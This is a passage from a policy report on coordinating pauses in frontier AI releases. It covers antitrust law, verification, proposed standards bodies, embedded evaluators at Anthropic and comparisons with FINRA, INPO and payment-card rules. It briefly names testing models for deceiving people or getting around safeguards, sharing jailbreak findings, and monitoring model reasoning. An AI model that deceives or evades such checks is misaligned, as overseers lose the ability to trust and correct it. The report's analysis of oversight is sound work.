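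AISI found that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If outsiders continue at the same pace, a hold could help for roughly that long. In the hospital example, an unprotected model added $200 million of expected harm a year, so holding it for four months would avoid about $67 million of expected harm, and seven months about $117 million. After that, the threshold would do little to reduce that particular danger unless hospitals had used the time to improve their defences.

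The best length for a pause therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the leading companies' models. If the companies repair their safeguards in three months, they can release a protected model before an unprotected open one comes out. If they hold for a year, attackers may have an open model for five to eight months while defenders still cannot use the companies' protected versions. A hold could also change the lag. It would slow outsiders down if they learn partly from the leaders' released models, but otherwise a long hold would let them catch up.

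Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown would give up the lead to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. But Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. A lag of several months leaves room for short pauses to fix known problems, but much less for a pause of a year or two that Chinese developers have not joined.

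### What verification can change

Amodei treats verification as the step that makes the rest of his plan possible. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for other companies to do the same. The later steps are common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

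The argument is strong if the companies are in a stag hunt. Each would then keep to the threshold if it were confident enough that the others would, and an evaluator who can see inside a rival provides better evidence of that than the rival's press releases. Faster detection would also help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a company would have less time to benefit from a breach. Alberto reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Each company can now see whether the others follow through before making a promise that demands more of it.

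Sceptics reply that the companies might still break the agreement openly. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a company releases its model even when it knows what its rival will do, so better information doesn't change the outcome. Lawfare expects serious technical problems with verification and "huge incentives" for participants to defect and gain market power. Alberto accepts that Amodei is mostly honest but doubts the plan will happen, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any wish to slow down. He notes that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

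The Accord will be an early test of verification among American companies. CNA reported that its signatories have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor who finds a breach can report it, but because the Accord is voluntary, any penalty would have to come from customers, investors or a government.

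## Staying within competition law

Companies may break competition law by promising each other to hold back a dangerous model. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would make a joint pause more reliable. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the same features would help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an agreement.

### Why agreeing not to sell is risky

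Suppose the only two bakeries in a town agree to close on Sundays. Customers lose a day's service, and neither bakery has to worry that the other will take its Sunday customers. Either bakery could lawfully have decided to close on its own. The same reasoning applies when AI companies agree not to release a model. Customers wait longer for a better product, and each company has less pressure to improve its models or lower its prices.

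Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that reads about a rival's failed test and decides alone to delay its own model has made no agreement. But courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even without a signed contract.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove only that the competitors made such an agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good.

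Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and each member of the agreement can be liable for the whole sum. If an illegal pause by four companies cost their customers $200 million, the damages would be $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from one company. The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also sue.

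### Five acts, from publishing a test to pausing together

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects most safety cooperation to be lawful under the rule of reason. The legal risk rises as companies move from sharing knowledge to restricting what they sell.

| Act | Likely treatment in the United States | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
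| **Publishing test methods** | Lawful when a company acts alone | Adding an offer to hold back a model if rivals do the same |
| **Sharing results** | Rule of reason, with little risk for technical information about dangers | Revealing an unreleased model's abilities, price or launch date |
| **Adopting a common test** | Rule of reason, as for other technical standards | Writing the test so that a particular rival fails |
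| **Agreeing a common release line** | Uncertain | Binding each other to the line, or punishing companies that ignore it |
| **Agreeing to pause together** | Serious risk of per se illegality | Stopping models that have passed the test, or setting no end date |

For sharing results, the closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the DOJ and the FTC. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signature of an attack, unlikely to raise concerns. A warning that one jailbreak works on several companies' models is similar technical information. But if a company reports that an unreleased model has doubled its predecessor's score, rivals also learn what is coming, and perhaps when. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public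 ones. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

A shared release threshold is harder to classify, because any safety standard keeps some products off the market. If an independent body publishes a 50% threshold on a cyber test and each company decides for itself whether to follow it, the threshold resembles an ordinary product standard. If the companies instead sign a contract that forbids them to release any model that scores above 50%, the agreement looks more like a limit on output.

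A joint pause goes further, because it may stop a company from releasing a model that has passed every test. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The risk is small if companies pause voluntarily without an agreement, but a contract between them creates a considerable risk of per se illegality. A shared auditor is easier to defend because an outsider applies objective tests, though one company's failure would still stop another company's model. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also warns that a court could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output.

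Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements that are unfamiliar or that competitors need in order to offer the product at all. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason for college football in 1984 because teams can't play each other without common rules. AI companies can sell models without a joint pause, so the football argument helps them little. They would have a better chance arguing that a pause triggered by an independent test is too unfamiliar to condemn without examining its effects.

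### Whether safety counts as a defence

A court might refuse to weigh the harm a pause prevents, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

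This matters for the hospital example, because most of the patients, hospitals and insurers at risk are not buying the model. The court would look for benefits to competition, and preventing $100 million of harm to other people may not count as one. The companies would have a stronger case if they could show that a common test lets buyers compare models, or that hospitals that used to distrust AI products have started to buy them.

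Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. That is a reasonable argument for treating AI differently from engineering fees, but a company's lawyers would have to rely on it without a precedent.

### Three disputes over safety standards

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned plastic pipes that protect electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association was deciding whether to approve them in its model code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic ones, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Although the steel pipe makers had not broken the association's rules, a jury awarded a maker of plastic pipes $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld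 the verdict.

The Court accepted that safety standards can help competition if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure limits the influence of members with something to gain. An AI standards body could face a similar problem if companies that sell only closed models voted for a test that every model with downloadable weights failed. Those companies would need good technical evidence that the test measured danger.

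In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, although it had not approved their scheme and gained nothing from it. The vice-chairman of the society's committee on boiler safety devices was also an executive of the leading manufacturer. He helped arrange an official letter from the society that cast doubt on the safety of a competitor's device, and the manufacturer's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers. A standards body would take the same risk if it let an OpenAI employee decide whether Google's model had passed.

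The third dispute most resembles the AI case, because the companies were cooperating on a safety problem. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association over their joint programme on pollution controls. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to share patents and to install the equipment only on agreed dates. According to the complaint, they could have fitted one device nationwide on 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. The companies and the association settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about the controls.

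The alleged agreement meant no company had to fear a cleaner rival. European regulators found a similar problem in 2021, when they fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The two had agreed with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, so none of them had to compete to clean it more than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

An AI standard could have the same effect if companies treated its requirements as a maximum. Suppose the standard requires safeguards that stop 90% of determined attackers. A company that can stop 99% should be free to do so, advertise the difference and release its safeguards early. If companies agreed that nobody would exceed 90%, or that everyone would wait until next year to introduce better safeguards, they would be repeating what the government accused the car makers of doing.

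### What US law already protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work by competitors. Congress passed it in 1984 for research, extended it to production in 1993, and added standards bodies in 2004. It requires courts to judge the covered work under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the DOJ and the FTC, it also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the earlier example would be $200 million instead of $600 million. Defendants who win may be able to recover their legal fees.

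Competitors who contract to design attack exercises or exchange technical benchmarks would probably qualify as a research venture. But the Act excludes market division, unnecessary exchanges of price and sales data, and agreements that restrict how a member markets or supplies its own products. It therefore covers a shared test much better than a shared threshold for release, and it probably does not cover a joint pause.

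The 2004 extension protects an organisation that develops voluntary standards by consensus, with open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures and a right of appeal, but it does not protect the companies that take part. It covers the organisation's work on writing a standard and checking whether products meet it. If the law had existed at the time, it could have limited the engineering society's damages in *Hydrolevel*, but it would not have helped the steel-pipe makers in *Allied Tube*. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to open its process to other interests to qualify.

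Felstead would amend the Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Another option is an exemption for sharing information, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would allow companies to exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce such risks, while the DOJ and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue for a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. An exemption for information would make it legally safer to warn a rival about a dangerous ability, but agreeing with the rival to stop selling would remain risky.

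The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, competitors can carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has initiated. The attorney general must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that a less restrictive one would not be enough. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that the second Trump administration has authorised this for munitions and nuclear energy. A common threshold for models that can attack critical infrastructure might qualify too. But Trump has opposed a slowdown, and no published court decision defines the limits of the protection.

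### European rules on standards

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard-setting agreement will normally be lawful if anyone may participate, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and everybody can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

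A common test could meet all four conditions. A release line that binds members would fail the third, though it would not automatically be illegal. The companies could still try to show that the agreement produces benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. The Commission accepts in its sustainability guidance that benefits to society can count if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the product's customers. An AI company might argue by analogy that its customers are also hospital patients. This argument is more promising than it would be under *Professional Engineers*, though the Commission wrote the guidance mainly for matters such as pollution and working conditions.

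If the argument fails, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. European companies can also follow the same rules without an agreement between them, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks.

### The dispute over a waiver in autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay called for the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express, from Bloomberg).

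OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, which existing law can often allow. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate how fast they develop AI, which is much closer to an agreement on output. OpenAI could be right about safety conversations while Anthropic is right about coordinating the pace of development.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was hostile to an exemption. Speaking for himself on 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and freedom from antitrust law, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. Two days later Stanley Woodward, the DOJ's antitrust head, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the administration was considering updating the 2014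 cybersecurity guidance for AI. Woodward offered to meet any frontier company with a concern and said that none had asked.

Two former officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said AI had no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety cooperation doesn't need an exemption because the law does not prohibit it. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

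Senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in a draft of the annual defence legislation, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* noted that other lawmakers questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Anthropic has also proposed a bill that could avoid the problem in extreme cases. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A company that stopped because of a court order would not need its rivals' agreement. In late November, Tam wrote in *United States* that the bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory AI safety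 rules had yet to become law.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs present Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky.

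The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Several chief executives can support the same idea without committing to act together, and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not others did. But a company can't prevent such a suit by getting a favorable statement from the DOJ, because neither private plaintiffs nor state attorneys general have to follow it.

A panel of antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November mostly opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One warned in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Others suggested a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The agencies could also replace the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December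 2024. Those guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful if the members' combined market share was at most 20%, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs. Felstead doubts that either test would help the leading AI companies, so new guidelines would need a rule for safety work that does not depend on market share.

A business review letter seems the best first step for a common test. The companies could describe to the DOJ the test procedure, the information they would exchange and the membership rules, and change the plan if the DOJ objected. For a joint pause, a letter would leave the companies too exposed to private lawsuits, and a legal duty to pause would be much safer.

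### Designs that lower the risk

Companies can reduce their legal risk without waiting for Congress, but the legally safer designs for a common standard lack some of the control that would make it effective.

**Open membership** makes it harder to claim that the standard exists to exclude competitors. Any developer should be able to join, comment and take the test on the same terms. This slows decisions and makes it more likely that members who want weak rules will outvote the rest. In *Allied Tube*, one side recruited voters, so the body should limit how many votes each interest group has. Even with open membership, it should give details of dangerous techniques only to people who need them.

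Independent decision-makers avoid the conflict of interest in *Hydrolevel*. Company engineers can explain how a model works, while people with no stake in its release set the threshold and judge the result. Those people will know less about unreleased models and may take longer to act. Engineers from three companies might agree on a response to a new jailbreak within a week, while an outside panel is still arranging access to the models.

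Published criteria let a developer see why its model failed and challenge the result. But publication also helps companies tune their models to the test, and it may show attackers which abilities the test misses. The body can limit these problems by publishing the definition, scoring rule and threshold while keeping the questions secret.

**Keeping prices and launch dates confidential** stops companies from using safety meetings to plan sales together. Companies can send test results to an outside examiner, who tells the other members only whether a released model passed. But a company holding back a model would then not know whether a rival was about to launch. It would learn that the rival had broken the agreement only after the release, when it might already have lost customers.

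**Unilateral adoption** gives the strongest legal protection of the five, provided that each company decides for its own reasons whether to follow the published standard, records those reasons and remains free to leave. If the companies first agree in private that they will all adopt it, announcing their decisions separately will not protect them.

It is also the least effective option, because no company can make its rivals hold back a model or punish them for releasing one. Each company would have to trust the others to hold back too, as in the earlier stag hunt. A company can make its own promise more credible by putting it in customer contracts or a specific public claim. Customers could then sue if the company broke the contract, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims. These penalties would not require an agreement between competitors, but they would last only as long as the company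 left the promise in its contracts and policies.

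## Who runs the standard and checks compliance

A company can change commitments it sets for itself, so proposals for a durable standard usually give part of the work to somebody else. Different parties can write the tests, run them, stop a release that fails, and pay for it all. In American drug regulation, the manufacturer runs and pays for the clinical trials, while a government agency decides what the trials have to show and whether the drug can be sold.

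### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid staff and enough computing power for large tests.

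The plan has five steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs adopt good practices, such as publishing technical details of their models, vetting key staff and funding enough safety research.
3. A lab voluntarily shares each new frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test it for cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities, and for signs that it deceives people or gets around its safeguards.
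4. After release, the lab and the body deal with any critical weakness that comes to light.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US market.

The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult the labs when developing the first tests, then build enough expertise to write its own held-out tests. The rules could apply to models from any country, with open or closed weights, and would exempt all models below the frontier.

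Using benchmark scores rather than training compute to decide who is covered has an advantage, because a capable model trained with little compute would still count. But somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a company can score lower by putting less effort into elicitation. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to score high. That may work while the review is voluntary. Once a failed review can keep a model off the American market, a company just below the threshold has a good reason to stay below it.

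"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would comply. The standard would need a minimum period and a deadline for the results. AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks came too late to inform the model's release.

The fifth step would replace advice with a licensing requirement. Hassabis sets no date for it and does not specify who would decide that the tests were ready. Even with this requirement, the United States could more easily stop American cloud companies from offering a foreign model that failed the tests than stop people from downloading its weights from a foreign site.

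### The body that three companies are planning

Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

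Their answer is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It is also modeled on FINRA, but no equivalent of the SEC oversees it. As of early December 2026, the companies have not confirmed a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. 李 writes that it is intended to support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors.

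The working group has not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Industry insiders doubt that it has enough expertise and money to test increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some members of the working group want to supplement CAISI's tests. If SAFA and CAISI tested the same model and got different results, a company could cite whichever result it preferred, unless the two had agreed in advance whose result would count.

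People under discussion to lead SAFA include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. As of September, some of them had not been formally approached. These people know the subject well, but they also have ties to the field. If Barnes advised a body that certified auditors, METR would need somebody else to certify it, and Christiano would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether an OpenAI model had passed.

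Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's rules could apply to them later if their models crossed its thresholds. Nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that ignored it.

### Amodei's agency with the power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a threshold of training compute would have to be tested for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism.

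The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei calls the second option a "regulatory markets" approach. Private testers can pay higher salaries and compete to invent better methods, but if developers choose their own testers, testers can also win business by being lenient. The government could remove this incentive by assigning testers itself and repeating some of their work.

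Amodei's five principles of 30 November go further. Common Dreams lists them as mandatory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors, and safety thresholds for further progress. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises his essay, the principles would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and could stop a model that was too capable for its protections even if it posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

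The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. If a new generation arrives every 180 days, a 14-day wait keeps the latest model out of capability research for about 8% of the time before its successor appears, and a 90-day wait keeps it out for half that time. If AI help cut the interval to 90 days, the 90-day wait would cover all of it. The wait would therefore restrict research more as progress sped up, although companies could still use the previous model. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

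Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, a draft from October, would have let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. When somebody introduces a strong bill, Anthropic's public support, or lack of it, will be better evidence of its commitment than the essay or the October draft.

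### What companies and governments have signed

The White House Accord of 29 September has more signatories than SAFA has founders, but it leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

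CNA (2026) reported that, under the timetable of 3 December, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The timetable lets outsiders check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But it sets no common test or threshold, and the phrase "minimum internal standards" would allow each of the six companies to set a different minimum. An auditor could truthfully report that one company's monitoring worked as intended even if it would have failed a rival's standard.

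Voluntary agreements with a president can also lose force when the political situation changes. In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained promises on security testing and information sharing from several AI companies, and others joined later. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only a handful publicly said they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024). The promises had some effect, since several companies had improved their testing and security. Companies made less progress on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems, which would have exposed them to more scrutiny.

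BetaKit lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories of the Paris call of November 2026, and counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Libnanews had counted seven companies. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The companies that signed promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises.

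CAISI has the main testing role within the US government. Amodei wrote in his June essay that an earlier executive order had moved "incrementally towards a greater role for government in AI", but he wanted Congress to go further. CAISI can tell a company and the rest of the government what a model can do. Amodei's November proposal would give CAISI, or a similar agency, the power to act on its findings.

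| Design | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who can block a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis's body** | The body, at first in consultation with the labs | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, failing the tests would bar a model from the US market | Mostly industry |
| **SAFA (planned)** | The body | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA | No power announced | Not announced |
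| **Amodei's agency** | A government agency sets the thresholds | The agency or testers it licenses | The government | Not specified |
| **White House Accord** | Each company | Each company and the auditor it hires | Only the company itself | Each company |
| **Paris call** | Signatories promise to develop common standards | Independent testers, as far as companies permit | Only the company itself | Not specified |

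### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who receives a finished model cannot see whether its developer ignored an alarm during training. In September, Amodei called for embedded evaluators who would also examine training, check the company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

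Anthropic put this into practice on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. METR keeps the six separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

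Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is at the third level, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those at the second. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, without revealing the redacted material.

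Companies did not offer these terms at first. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks the companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Some of that property is relevant to risk. For example, if a change in architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an evaluator who cannot see the architecture may notice the problem without learning what caused it.

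Six people also have to cover a very large company. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside big banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He would treat six researchers as a pilot.

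The size of the evaluation team affects which breaches it can find. Suppose a company takes 1,000 safety decisions a year and the evaluators have time to examine a random 100. They would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one breach if the company broke its rules in ten decisions, but only a 10% chance if it broke them in one. A small team could therefore detect habitual carelessness fairly well but would probably miss a single serious breach. It could do better by examining the most dangerous decisions first, provided the company did not control which decisions those were.

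The access has already produced one significant result. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This suggests that Anthropic may be close to its own threshold for automated research, which is a doubling. An outsider without internal data would have struggled to measure this. But the finding also supports Amodei's argument for slower development, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR wanted to publish something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

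### What comparable bodies achieved

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's body and SAFA, has strong sanctions because they have legal backing. A brokerage firm that deals with the American public generally has to be a member, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Even with these powers, FINRA failed for years to stop a fraud of about $7 billion at Robert Allen Stanford's group of companies. Its own 2009 review found that staff had received warnings but had not pursued them properly.

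In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private organisation probably cannot exercise that much power without a government check. An AI standards body that kept models off the American market would be open to the same legal challenge. It would need a government agency that could review its decisions within days, because a model loses much of its commercial value in a few months.

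American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site and gives it a confidential grade. The chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s, but government regulation also became stricter over that period, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone.

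INPO has had most influence when the regulator was ready to act. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the company's leadership to the board, and the top executives left. Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to police one another, since one more accident could have closed every plant in the country. They rarely competed for the same customers, so they gained little from one another's trouble. AI companies share the risk of an industry-wide shutdown only in part, and they do compete for the same customers.

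Payment card companies enforce a security standard through contracts. In 2006, five of them, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council to manage the Payment Card Industry (PCI) data security standard. Shops' contracts with banks require them to follow it, and those that don't may pay penalties or lose the right to accept cards. Larger shops need outside assessments. The sanctions are credible because few shops can survive without card payments, and because the card companies imposing them are not the businesses being inspected. But a certificate covers only what an assessor saw on the day. The retailer Target obtained one in September 2013, and attackers stole the details of about 40 million cards before the end of the year.

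The chemical industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a standard with hardly any sanctions, in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but nobody outside the companies checked that they had, and the association did not expel those that fell behind. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved no faster. The association later required outside certification.

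Responsible Care resembles the Paris call, and the Accord differs from it mainly in requiring outside auditors. FINRA, INPO and the card companies could each threaten something their members needed, whether a licence, affordable insurance or a way to get paid. Hassabis's plan would eventually use access to the American market as leverage. SAFA has no such leverage yet, but it could copy the card companies' approach. Banks and hospitals could refuse to buy a model that had not passed, and cloud providers could make passing a condition of renting enough computers to train one. However, the largest cloud providers develop their own frontier models or own stakes in companies that do, so they would be less neutral than Visa is towards a supermarket.

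### Sharing incidents

A standards body can also learn about failures that its tests missed. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence melted much of the core at Three Mile Island. The operators there had never heard of the first incident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later built a system that screens events at every plant and sends the lessons to all the others.

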